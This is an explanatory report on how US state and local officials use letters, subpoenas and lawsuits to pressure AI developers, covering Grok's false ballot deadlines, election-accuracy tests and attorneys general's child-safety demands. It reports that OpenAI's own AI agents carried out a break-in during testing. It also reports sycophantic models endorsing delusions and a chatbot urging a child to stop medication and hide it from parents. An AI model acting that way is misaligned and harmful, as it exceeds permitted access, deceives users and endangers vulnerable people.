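# How US state and local officials pressure AI developers

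## Which state and local officials press AI companies, and with what tools?

State and local officials in the United States press AI companies to change how their models behave, and the force of a request depends greatly on which official makes it. Most of this pressure falls somewhere between a letter that threatens no penalty and a subpoena. On August 5, 2024, five state election officials wrote to Elon Musk on the letterhead of the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024), urging a fix to Grok, the chatbot on his social platform X, which had given users false ballot deadlines. The officials cited no statute and named no penalty, and they had no power to impose one. Two years later, the Alabama Attorney General's Office, in *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), told OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, "YOU ARE ORDERED TO APPEAR". OpenAI had until 10 a.m. on September 14, 2026 to hand over its records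 of a break-in by its own AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little human direction.

### The offices

The secretary of state is the chief election officer in most states. Voters elect most secretaries, and governors or legislatures choose the rest. The governor appointed Pennsylvania's secretary, one of the five who signed the Grok letter. Secretaries oversee ballots and candidate filings and can look into complaints about them. Where state law lets them impose penalties, those mostly apply to people inside the election system, such as a campaign that files late. A software company that gives out a wrong deadline is outside that system, so a secretary who suspects it has broken the law generally has to take the matter to a prosecutor or the attorney general.

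The attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, is the official AI companies have most reason to worry about. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states and the District of Columbia, according to Horton (2025), *The Use and Misuse of Consumer Protection Enforcement Authority*. Maine's legislature and Tennessee's supreme court choose theirs, and governors appoint them in the other five states. Only the governors of Alaska and Wyoming can dismiss the attorney general at will, so attorneys general in the other 48 states can open investigations their governors do not want. Legislatures can take away an attorney general's powers by statute, but they cannot order or forbid a particular lawsuit.

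Voters are the remaining check on attorneys general, but Horton doubts that they pay enough attention to be an effective one. In all ten states that elected an attorney general in 2024, fewer people voted in that race than in the presidential race. This is weak evidence, since many voters skip the lower races on the ballot. Horton's larger complaint is that attorneys general increasingly treat the office as a step toward a governorship or a legislative seat and choose consumer cases that suit that ambition. Horton's two examples are Ken Paxton of Texas, a Republican, and Rob Bonta of California, a Democrat who has since sued OpenAI.

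An attorney general can investigate almost any business practice that affects the state's consumers, and in many states can also investigate antitrust violations and charities. The office usually asks a court to fine a company, or gets the company to agree to pay, rather than imposing a fine itself.

City attorneys are their cities' lawyers, and they mostly defend the city and enforce its ordinances. Voters elect them in Los Angeles and San Francisco, while in many other places the mayor or the council appoints them. California also lets the city attorneys of its largest cities sue businesses in the name of the state's people, under the same consumer statute that the attorney general uses. Alabama gives a similar role to its district attorneys, the local prosecutors. The Alabama Legislature's *Section 8-19-8* (2023) lets them seek an injunction against a deceptive business, as the attorney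 general can.

City agencies, such as a consumer-affairs or licensing department, have narrower powers. Their heads usually answer to a mayor, and they can investigate and fine only under city rules or powers the state has given them. City councils can sometimes issue their own subpoenas. The California Supreme Court's *Dana Point Safe Harbor v. Super. Ct* (2010) arose after a judge ordered several medical-marijuana collectives to comply with a council's subpoena.

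### How an old statute reaches a chatbot

State consumer-protection laws can apply to chatbots, though no legislature had them in mind, because the statutes regulate how a business behaves and mostly don't limit which products are covered. Every state and the District of Columbia lets its attorney general sue over "unfair or deceptive" practices, according to Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*, though the coverage and remedies differ. Alabama's act, which is fairly typical in structure, doesn't need a new entry for each new product. The legal handbook chapter *Alabama* describes a long list of forbidden practices, including pyramid schemes, followed by a catch-all for "any other unconscionable, false, misleading, or deceptive act or practice".

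A deception claim has three basic elements in the version that the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer regulator, set out in 1983 and that many states follow:

- The company made a statement, left something out or engaged in some practice.
- This was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The point was material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chose to do.

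The state usually does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. With a chatbot, it can be harder to show that the company made the statement at all. If a model tells a user that it is a licensed therapist, the company can argue that the statement was not its own. This is one reason for officials to prefer claims about what the company itself promised. Bonta's suit makes such a claim, alleging that OpenAI's assurances about safety and security were deceptive, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

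An unfairness claim does not require a false statement. Under the test Congress wrote into federal law in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Some states use this test, and others still use an older, looser one, under which a practice can be unfair because it offends public policy or is unethical. If a companion chatbot encourages a distressed child to self-harm, the injury is plain and the child can hardly be expected to avoid it. The company's best defense is that the same model helps many users and that these benefits outweigh the injury. The state will reply that the right comparison is with the same model plus a safeguard.

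California's consumer-protection law covers "unlawful" practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of another statute can also violate it. In 2025 the California Attorney General's Office issued two legal advisories to tell AI developers, sellers and users that existing state law binds them.

State consumer protection laws have limits, which vary by state. Michigan's act exempts conduct that another law specifically authorizes. In 2023 a Michigan appeals court held that the attorney general could not even issue subpoenas to the drug maker Eli Lilly over insulin prices, because federal law authorized the company to make and sell insulin. The National Association of Attorneys General noted in February 2024 that the state's supreme court had agreed to hear the appeal. A general-purpose chatbot has no comparable federal approval, so its maker would have a harder time using the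 same defense.

### The steps from a warning to a judgment

Officials can take these steps in any order and often skip some. The mildest step is a public warning. *Consumer Protection* (Stempson 2018), a chapter of NAAG's handbook, describes the consumer alerts that attorneys general send through the press and social media about unsafe products and new scams. The company has no duty to respond, but it risks bad publicity and will find it harder to say later that nobody had raised the problem.

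An official can send a company a letter with questions about its conduct. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, calls one form of this a "voluntary access letter". The company may decline to answer, but the official can then demand the same answers by subpoena. Replying is also risky, because a false or careless answer can be used as evidence.

In a preservation letter, an official tells a company to stop deleting records because litigation may follow. The duty to keep them comes more from general law than from the letter. Courts expect a business to keep relevant records once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and a company that has received such a letter can hardly claim it didn't foresee one. If it lets chat logs or test records expire, a judge can impose sanctions and, in serious cases, tell jurors to assume that the missing records would have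 hurt the company.

In a cease-and-desist letter, an official demands that a company stop named conduct. Alabama joined a coalition of states that sent one to OpenAI in August 2026, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026). The states wanted OpenAI to halt the tests behind the break-in until it could show that it could run them under control. Such a letter gives the official's reading of the law, which the company may dispute. But if the company carries on and a court later sides with the official, it will have done so after a clear warning, and many state statutes reserve civil penalties, or the larger ones, for knowing or willful violations. Some attorneys general also have statutory authority to *require* a violator to cease and desist, as Stempson notes. Such an order has legal force, so the company's lawyers first need to determine whether they have received a letter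 or an order.

An investigative subpoena, which some states call a civil investigative demand, creates a duty to respond. An attorney general can issue one without filing a lawsuit or going to a judge. *Ala. Code § 8-19-9* (2026) allows it "before any action is commenced", and the California Supreme Court held decades ago that no formal hearing need be pending. The demands can be broad. Alabama made sixteen requests of OpenAI, including one for the identity of every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. OpenAI also had to preserve anything relevant, list each document it withheld as privileged, and supply a sworn statement that its search was complete.

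An official must go to court before a company that refuses a subpoena can be punished. The California Legislature's *Government Code section 11187* has the head of the department petition a superior court. Under *Government Code section 11188*, the judge orders the company to appear and explain its refusal, then directs it to comply if the subpoena was properly issued. Disobeying that order is contempt of court. The Arizona Legislature's *44-1527. Failure to supply information or obey subpoena; hearing* goes further by letting the attorney general ask a court to stop the company from selling or advertising the product under investigation until it complies. A chatbot maker could therefore have to leave the state's market before anyone had proved a violation.

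Companies can fight a subpoena, but they usually have to follow the proper procedure, and they usually lose. In one Massachusetts case that NAAG summarizes, a supplier of protective gear wrote back to decline instead of filing a motion. The court held that the supplier had therefore given up its argument that Massachusetts courts had no jurisdiction over it. In New York, the meat company Tyson Foods went to court and lost because it could not show that the documents were "utterly irrelevant to any proper inquiry". In April 2026, the US Supreme Court opened a newer route by letting a religious nonprofit challenge New Jersey's demand for donor information in federal court. Sidley's *Supreme Court's First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options* explains that the justices decided the nonprofit could bring the case but did not strike down the demand.

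A state can sue soon after issuing a subpoena. California subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30, 2026 and sued on November 16. Once sued, a company must answer the complaint or lose by default, and must give the state evidence under the court's rules. The amount at stake depends heavily on how a judge counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, along with restitution and the surrender of profits. If a court counted 10,000 misled customers as 10,000 violations, the penalties would total $25 million per defendant, and popular chatbots have far more than 10,000 users.

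Most consumer cases that get this far end in a settlement, which takes one of two forms. In an assurance of voluntary compliance, the company promises to change its conduct and the state files no complaint. Stempson writes that breaking the promise is typically *prima facie* evidence of a violation, so the state has a strong advantage in any later case. In a consent decree, the state files a complaint and a judge signs the agreed terms. A company that breaks them can face contempt. A judgment after trial is binding in the same way, but the company has no say in its wording.

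### Where "informal" ends

Pressure to change how a model behaves is informal until a court or a binding regulatory order requires the change, or the company signs an enforceable promise. A subpoena is the first point at which the company has to do something, but it compels only documents and testimony. A company that retrains its chatbot or adds an age check while under subpoena, or even in the middle of a lawsuit, is still doing so by choice, unless a judge has already issued a temporary order.

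Formal powers give weight even to a polite letter, because both sides know what the sender could do next. When 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about child safety in August 2025, NAAG said in its announcement that the letter proposed no specific enforcement actions, but that the signers would use "all available legal and regulatory tools". A secretary of state could make the same requests but could not honestly add that warning.

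It is unclear how much this pressure changes what companies do. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) reports that Facebook shelved a version of Instagram for children after a multistate letter asked it to. But federal officials were pushing for the same thing, and NAAG has an interest in crediting the states' letter.

### How attorneys general act together

The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) is a forum for its members and has no power over companies. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, attorneys general or their staff write and revise joint letters, while NAAG sets up the calls and collects signatures. If a bipartisan group of at least 36 attorneys general agrees, the letter can go out on NAAG's letterhead. This threshold screens out purely partisan complaints, so a company that receives such a letter can expect the issue to outlast a change of party in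 a few states. Smaller groups can still send joint letters without the letterhead.

Joint investigations need more organization than single-state ones. According to Stempson, a few lead states and an executive committee do more of the work than the other participating states, and there is no official minimum number of states. Pooling staff especially helps small offices. When Stempson wrote, consumer-protection divisions ranged from two people to 45, which is a small staff for investigating a large AI company. Joint investigations can suit the company too, because defendants sometimes ask to settle every state's claims at once. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI about subjects including its data practices and its handling of minors, Tom's Hardware reported.

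The states have worked this way since a settlement with General Motors in the late 1970s, and by 2021 they were concluding 25 to 35 multistate settlements a year. Some changed a company's practices nationwide. After the 2017 data breach at the credit bureau Equifax, fifty attorneys general obtained a $425 million fund for consumers and $175 million for the states, and Equifax had to rework its data security.

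Each state still decides for itself whether to join, and in a multistate settlement each usually files its own agreement in its own court. An attorney general doesn't have to belong to NAAG to take part. Alabama's attorney general left in April 2021 but, as Kelley Drye's *Three State AGs to Leave the National Association of Attorneys General* notes, kept signing the association's letters and joining multistate settlements.

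## What happened when election officials asked for Grok's voting answers to be fixed?

X added a link to an official voting website, probably because five secretaries of state had written to complain about Grok. But X had corrected the false deadlines before the officials wrote, and the link did not make Grok's own answers more accurate. When researchers tested a newer version of Grok on voters' questions two years later, about a third of its English answers were incomplete, outdated or wrong.

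### From the false post to the Vote.gov link

Within hours of Joe Biden leaving the presidential race on July 21, 2024, Grok produced a post stating that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states: Alabama, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington. All nine still allowed changes to the presidential ticket. People who believed Grok might have concluded that the Democrats could no longer put Kamala Harris on the ballot, which is how CNN's *Election officials urge Elon Musk to stop his AI chatbot* (2024) described the error. They would not have missed a chance to register or vote, because the deadlines were for candidates.

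Only paying X subscribers could use Grok at the time, and it carried a disclaimer that users should verify its answers. But users shared the answer on several platforms. The officials wrote that it had reached millions of people but did not explain where that figure came from.

X corrected the answer on July 31, and the officials sent their letter on August 5, so the letter cannot have caused the correction. The secretaries later accused X of leaving the error up for ten days even after learning it was false. Minnesota's Steve Simon, who led the effort, told the Washington Post that X had responded with a "shoulder shrug", according to Axios' *Musk's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, secretaries of state say* (2024). Both remarks suggest that someone had raised the problem with X in July, and that complaint might have led to the correction. X did not respond to reporters, and it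 is unclear what prompted the fix.

Four of the five signers were Democrats. The fifth, Al Schmidt of Pennsylvania, is a Republican who had resisted Donald Trump's attempts to interfere with Philadelphia's 2020 results. No official from Alabama, Indiana, Ohio or Texas signed, although Grok had been just as wrong about those states' deadlines.

The officials asked X to direct users with election questions to CanIVote.org, a website run by the National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS). On August 21, X's head of government affairs for the US and Canada told Simon's office that Grok would now send them to Vote.gov instead, according to the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Secretaries of State Welcome Changes to X's AI Search Assistant* (2024). The press reported the change on August 26. The letter deserves some credit, since X made the change within 16 days and reported it to the office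 that had organized the letter. That office described the change as coming "after a request", but X did not publicly explain why it made the change.

The federal government runs Vote.gov with the Election Assistance Commission and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The substitution hardly mattered for voters in 2024, because both sites direct people to their state or local election office, and the five secretaries called both trustworthy. A state official who asked for the same change today would probably have more reason to insist on the states' own site. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, said in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that CISA has withdrawn much of the training and free services it used to give election officials, and that many of them no longer trust the federal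 government. He did not say that Vote.gov misinforms anyone.

### What the link left alone

*Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot* (Fernando, 2024) reports that the new notice appeared above Grok's answer and sent users to Vote.gov for reliable, current information on the 2024 elections. Users who kept reading still got whatever Grok generated. The link let careful users check the answer, and it was an easy concession for X because it didn't require retraining the model or keeping track of fifty states' election rules. The notice also referred specifically to 2024, so X would have had to rewrite it to keep it useful for the next election.

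Users were also flooding X with fake pictures of Harris and Trump made with Grok's image generator. Fernando pointed out that the change did not seem to address this, but the secretaries had written only about voting information, not images. States that passed laws to address election deepfakes have had trouble in court.

The secretaries of state could only ask for a fix, because their powers are mostly limited to the election system. So they relied on embarrassment in their letter. The Minnesota Secretary of State and the other signers quoted Musk's 2022 post that the platform should become "by far the most accurate source of information about the world", then pointed to a competitor that was already doing what they wanted.

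Attorneys general also wrote to AI companies that year, and they could cite the law. In September 2024 the California Attorney General (2024) reminded eight companies, including X and OpenAI, that state laws against deceiving or intimidating voters may apply to AI-generated content. ABC News' *New York AG Letitia James warns tech giants against allowing election-related misinformation* reported that James, New York's attorney general, wrote to ten companies. Grok's July error would have been hard to prosecute, though, because laws against deceiving voters usually require that somebody did it knowingly, and there is no sign that anyone at X meant to publish a wrong deadline.

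### The arrangement with OpenAI

The competitor was OpenAI, which had announced in January 2024, six months before Grok's error, that it was working with NASS. ChatGPT would send people to CanIVote.org when they asked certain procedural questions, such as where to vote. The arrangement brought voters to the secretaries' own site and let OpenAI hand off questions that its model was liable to get wrong.

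OpenAI (2024) reported that about 1 million ChatGPT responses directed people to CanIVote.org in the month before the election. OpenAI did not report how many people followed the link, or how often ChatGPT answered a voting question without providing the link, so the figure can't show how many voters ended up better informed.

A link also doesn't correct the answer next to it, and chatbots' election answers in 2024 were often inaccurate. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a test at the start of that year in which election officials and AI researchers rated 130 responses from five models and judged about half of them inaccurate. Seth Bluestein, a Republican city commissioner in Philadelphia who took part, said the chatbots were "not ready for primetime", according to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*. In July the Center for Democracy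 & Technology, a nonprofit, tested chatbots from five companies with 77 election queries and found incorrect information in more than a third of the answers.

James's office ran its own test that autumn, asking several chatbots sample questions, and found that they "frequently" gave inaccurate answers. It published the result on November 1, 2024, four days before the election, in a consumer alert warning New Yorkers not to rely on chatbots for voting information. The office did not name the chatbots or publish any counts, so the results can't be compared numerically with other tests. In *AG Warns Voters of Using AI Chatbots for Election Information*, the office described chatbots that gave a wrong registration deadline, which could have persuaded people that it was too late to register when it was not. Another chatbot answered incorrectly that voters in Kings County (Brooklyn) could vote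 early at any site in the county. That is generally true in the rest of the state, but New York City assigns each voter to particular early-voting sites.

James addressed the alert to voters and did not demand that any company change its product. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, agreed with her. Its spokesperson said that Claude was not trained often enough to provide real-time election information and that the company directed users to authoritative sources, according to NBC Miami's *AI chatbots aren't reliable for voting information, government officials warn* (2024).

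### How accurate were the answers by 2026?

Chatbots had improved by the 2026 midterms, but how much depends on what a test counts as a good answer. The most encouraging result is in *AI and Elections* (2026), by States United, a nonprofit that supports state election officials. Its researchers tested the two products voters were most likely to encounter, ChatGPT and the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results.

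In September and October 2025 the researchers collected 497 responses, 281 from ChatGPT and 216 from Google, to three basic questions in six states: how to register, when the primary was and when the general election was. They checked the claims against official state websites and found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026 they collected another 402 responses in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. They also asked about mail ballots, polling places, candidates and vote counting, and found no factual errors in this second set.

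The two rounds are hard to compare directly because both the questions and the states changed. But the added questions seem harder, if anything, so ChatGPT's improvement is probably real. Google's zero is less meaningful because around February 2, partway through the second round, Google began replacing many of its written election summaries with bare lists of links, which contain no claims that could be wrong. In one of the test's two Google conditions, which used an account with a history of browsing election-skeptic sites, all 79 responses were lists of links.

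States United attributes the switch partly to commercial motives, based on what Google's AI replied when the researchers asked why the format had changed. The reply mentioned making search more "monetizable", but a model's explanation of its maker's business decisions is weak evidence of what the company intended.

Accurate answers could still leave out a lot. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list 88.9% of the time. It mentioned a state election website in 39.4% of its responses. Google's written summaries did so in 55.6%, and its bare lists of links never did, though some of the links led to state sites. States United treats referring voters to these websites as the most important measure in the study. The reasoning holds up because the office that sets or administers a deadline is the first to know when it changes, though an organization that works for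 election officials would naturally prefer that voters go to officials' websites.

ChatGPT mentioned a state site in 88.2% of its answers about the nearest polling place and in 33.6% of its other answers. A chatbot that doesn't know the user's address can do little except refer the user to a lookup tool. The companies could have their models refer users to state sites for other questions too.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation, tested Grok in June 2026. Its results are less favorable than those of States United, which did not test Grok. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions and five loaded ones for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 responses. They wrote full answers to the ordinary questions beforehand, using official sources. They then marked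 a response as incomplete if its core was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away at the polls.

By this stricter standard, 71% of the English answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, and 12% were outdated or plainly wrong. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4, 2026, a day late. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash got 84%. Grok 4.3 got 66%, close to the 64% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, so Grok no longer stood out as unusually inaccurate. In Spanish, the overall figure was only 55%, and Grok's was ten points lower than in English.

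The models were better at handling false claims than at explaining voting procedures. When the researchers asked leading questions about topics such as noncitizen voting or rigged machines, all six models usually refuted the false claim, and none endorsed it more than 4% of the time. This changes the priorities for election officials, because a chatbot is now more likely to give an outdated deadline or omit an identification rule than to spread a conspiracy theory.

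The test may have missed any notice that X attaches in its own app, because the researchers reached Grok and four of the other five models through developer interfaces instead of the apps that voters use. They also ran each question only once, and they chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, where models are most likely to make mistakes. States United found no errors, and the difference comes largely from this test's harder questions and stricter marking.

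A third test, by Forum AI, had worse results. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The test covered news and politics broadly, so it is a poorer guide to whether a chatbot can tell someone how to cast a ballot.

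### Officials and companies before the 2026 midterms

The secretaries of state do not appear to have sent AI companies another joint letter after the one about Grok, and in 2026 they mostly spoke to voters instead. At the NASS summer conference in July, Simon told reporters that people should get their information from election administrators, according to ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026). West Virginia's Kris Warner worried about incomplete questions. A voter who asks about Harrison County without naming the state, for example, could get an answer for one of seven other states with a county of that name. David Scanlan of New Hampshire, where a robocall had imitated Biden's voice in 2024, gave advice similar to Simon's but thought AI might eventually help officials reach voters quickly.

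A difference in the errors may partly explain why no second letter followed. In 2024, officials from nine states could all cite the same false post. A wrong answer about early voting in Brooklyn gives Michigan's secretary of state little reason to sign a letter, and such errors are hard to collect because a chatbot may answer the next user differently.

Others kept up some pressure. On October 14, James's office released an updated version of its 2024 voter guide, which again warned that chatbots can get polling places, deadlines and voting requirements wrong (Katz, 2026, *AG James releases updated guide on AI election misinformation*). The October warning to the companies themselves came from senior Democrats in Congress, who urged AI developers and social media companies to strengthen their safeguards against false voting information (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election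 security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*).

Election officials can also influence chatbots' answers without sending a letter. The models in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test relied heavily on government sites to answer ordinary voter questions, so an office can improve what chatbots tell its voters by keeping its pages current and easy for software to read. Both the institute and States United recommend this. In CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that campaigns are also thinking about how to format their material so that AI models will use it.

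OpenAI changed its approach. It gave its 2026 election plan first to Axios, which published *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026) on May 27. OpenAI mainly promised to show registration and voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles election rules with state and local officials. In 2024, ChatGPT had sent people to the secretaries' website. Under the new plan, it would answer them directly and link to official sources for checking. This is more convenient and should reduce errors, but more voters will rely on ChatGPT's version without visiting an official site.

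OpenAI does not mention CanIVote.org in the plan, and it mentions NASS mainly as a group to brief on cybersecurity. OpenAI also promised live vote counts from the Associated Press and said it would continue to ban political ads on its platform. On October 20, OpenAI updated *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) to announce that the Democracy Works service was live across languages. The election was two weeks away, and registration had closed in Texas and several other states. States United and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue ran their tests before this service was live, so neither test can show whether it helped.

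Anthropic took a simpler route by showing users who ask Claude about elections a banner that directs them to TurboVote, which Democracy Works also runs. Because the banner sits outside the generated answer, it appears whether or not the model gets the question right. The five secretaries had asked X for something similar in 2024. Democracy Works planned to supply its data to "the largest AI platforms" for the midterms, according to States United's *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026), so chatbots now rely on a single nonprofit for much of what they tell Americans about voting. An error in its data could reach users of several chatbots at once.

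On November 2, the day before the election, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong and were also recommending candidates.

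## What have attorneys general demanded from chatbot makers in joint letters?

Attorneys general sent AI companies two large joint letters in 2025. In the first, 44 of them warned the companies not to harm children but asked for no particular change. In the second, 42 asked the companies to commit by January 16, 2026, to sixteen changes. No company appears to have publicly accepted the list. Several added protections for teenagers in those months, but they were also under pressure from lawsuits and news reports, and some of the changes came before the letter that asked for them.

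### From a warning to a list

A Reuters report prompted the August letter. Reuters had obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, according to 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*. In the letter, the attorneys general wrote that they were "uniformly revolted". NAAG (2025) sent it on August 25 to Meta and twelve other recipients, ranging from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to small makers of companion chatbots, such as Chai AI and Replika.

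The attorneys general did not list changes for the companies to make or set a deadline for a reply. The closest they came to an instruction was that companies should see children "through the eyes of a parent, not the eyes of a predator". To explain why they were writing so early, they said social media had harmed children partly because "government watchdogs did not do their job fast enough".

Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, a Republican who helped lead the coalition, thought Meta's written rules were worse than a malfunction. In the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025), he said that a company can fix an algorithm that goes astray, but Meta's guidelines "affirmatively authorize grooming". The written policy made Meta an easy target because it showed that somebody at the company had made a decision. In December the attorneys general addressed the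 harder problem of chatbots that behave badly even though nobody at the company told them to.

The December letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2025) signed and posted online, went to the same thirteen addressees as the first. The attorneys general of Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts, two Republicans and two Democrats, led it. Thirty-four offices signed both letters. Tennessee and North Carolina, which had helped lead the first letter, did not sign the second. California, where eleven of the thirteen addressees are based, did not sign it either, and it is unclear why.

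The signatories wrote that reports had "implicated" chatbots in several deaths, including the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California. They also listed poisonings, domestic violence and hospitalizations for psychosis. The word "implicated" is appropriately cautious, because most of their sources were news stories and no court had found that a chatbot caused any of the deaths.

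The attorneys general also gave ten examples of what chatbots had told children. In one, a chatbot instructed a child to stop taking prescribed mental health medication and explained how to hide this from the parents. Eight of the ten examples cite the same report on Character.AI by the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action. These eight are useful evidence about Character.AI but provide little evidence about Apple or Microsoft, which received the same letter.

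### How a trained habit becomes an alleged defect

Sycophantic output flatters or agrees with the user at the expense of truth or safety. Models learn to produce it partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the company adjusts the model to give more answers like those rated highly. People tend to like being agreed with, so a model can learn to agree with them even when they are wrong.

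In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version endorsed users' harmful and delusional statements. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, by the legal blogger theinnovationattorney, reports that OpenAI withdrew the update four days after release and blamed a reward based on users' feedback, which had weakened the controls that kept the model accurate. The signatories of the December letter cite OpenAI's own account, which helps them show that a developer knew about the risk. Such knowledge could lead to larger penalties.

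The signatories say the companies may be breaking four kinds of law, which require them to:

- warn users of risks;
- avoid selling defective products;
- avoid unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices;
- protect children's privacy online.

The defect claim does not depend on the company's intent. In many states, a design is defective if the maker could reasonably have used a safer one. For the April 2025 update, a plaintiff could point to the previous version of the same model, which OpenAI restored. Naming a safer alternative is harder when a model has always been somewhat sycophantic, because the plaintiff must then show that a different training method would have worked.

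The signatories support their deception claim by calling sycophancy a "dark pattern". The term usually describes an interface that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. The attorneys general apply it to what a chatbot says, including its claims to be human and its efforts to keep people talking. The law firm Fox Rothschild warned clients that this theory could also apply to businesses that only put someone else's chatbot on their website.

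This argument is in some tension with the signatories' description of sycophancy as "unintended by the developer", since a dark pattern normally benefits the company that designed it. Even where intent doesn't matter, a judge may find it odd to call an accident a pattern of manipulation. By October 2026 eight states were instead alleging that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable in order to win users' trust, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

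The signatories' criminal theories are weaker because the crimes they cite generally require a guilty state of mind, and it is hard to say who had one when nobody at the company chose the chatbot's words. The signatories point out that many states make it a crime to encourage someone to commit a crime or to coerce someone into suicide. They cite the Massachusetts case of Michelle Carter, who was convicted after pressing her boyfriend to kill himself. Laws against giving mental health advice without a license are easier to apply, since the state mainly has to show that the company offered the service. The law firm Troutman (2026) reports that attorneys general are looking more closely at AI products sold as substitutes for licensed professionals.

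The signatories also cite newer statutes on children's online services in Maryland and Vermont, though Vermont's was not due to take effect until January 2027. They add that a chatbot violates parents' rights if it tells a child to keep secrets from their parents. The Supreme Court cases they cite to support this claim protect parents from the government, not from companies.

### Which of the sixteen demands could anyone check?

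The sixteen demands cover almost everything a company does with a model, from training to withdrawal. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | What the attorneys general asked for | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | "Reasonable and appropriate" safety tests, with a public commitment to release results before rollout | Whether results came out in time, but not whether the tests were good enough |
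| Outside audits | Independent audits and child-safety assessments that regulators can see; outside researchers free to test early and publish without approval | Whether the audits happened and who controlled publication |
| Incident reporting | A public log of incidents and fixes, response times, complaint statistics, and reports on datasets and likely problem areas | Whether the log exists, but not whether it is complete |
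| Warnings to users | A permanent warning on the chat screen; direct notice to users who received harmful outputs | The warning, at a glance; the notices, only with company records |
| Recall | Withdrawal of a product if the company cannot stop dangerous outputs | Whether a model is still available, but not when it should have gone |
| Executive responsibility | Named executives in charge of safety, performance reviews that count it, and safety decisions kept apart from revenue | The names; the rest needs internal documents |
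| Internal policies | Policies on sycophancy and dark patterns, training for the people who rate answers, and protection for staff who raise concerns | The documents, if the company hands them over |
| Children | No outputs that encourage grooming, drugs, violence, self-harm or secrecy from parents; conversations suited to the user's age; a published protocol on when to alert police, parents or clinicians | How often a test account gets a forbidden answer |

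The demands about children are among the easiest to test. An engineer can register an account as a 13-year-old, run the same scripted conversations many times and count the failures. The signatories also ask for a protocol that defines "whether and when" the company will report a conversation. It is easy to check whether a company has one, but a protocol that said "never" would meet the demand.

Engineers can measure sycophancy too. They can, for example, ask the model questions with known answers, have a simulated user object to each correct answer, and count how often the model abandons it. To test whether the model encourages delusions, they might have the simulated user insist for fifty messages that his neighbors are spying on him, since a model that disputes the claim at first may agree with it later. But the attorneys general do not choose a test, set a conversation length or say what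 failure rate they would accept, so any company could run an easy test and truthfully say it had complied.

The attorneys general also want tests that "ensure" a model does not produce potentially harmful outputs, which no test can do. Suppose a company runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no failures. By a standard statistical rule, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%. If the model has a million similar conversations a day, up to about 1,000 of them could still go wrong. Demanding a maximum failure rate would have been more useful, though attorneys general would be reluctant to say publicly how many harmful conversations are acceptable.

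The biggest drafting problem is the term "delusional output", which the signatories define as any output that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", including outputs that make the chatbot seem human. Read literally, this covers every factual mistake a chatbot makes, including Grok's wrong ballot deadlines. The signatories want companies to notify users exposed to "potentially harmful" delusional outputs. That qualifier helps, but they do not say who decides what is harmful. A company that took the demand seriously might send so many notices that people stopped reading them.

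On recalls, the signatories point to a checklist from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency that deals mostly with physical goods. Recalling a chatbot is different. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it within hours, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update once it had decided to act. But Meta has also released models that anyone can download, and it cannot get those copies back. The signatories don't distinguish between the two cases.

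### What the companies said and what they changed

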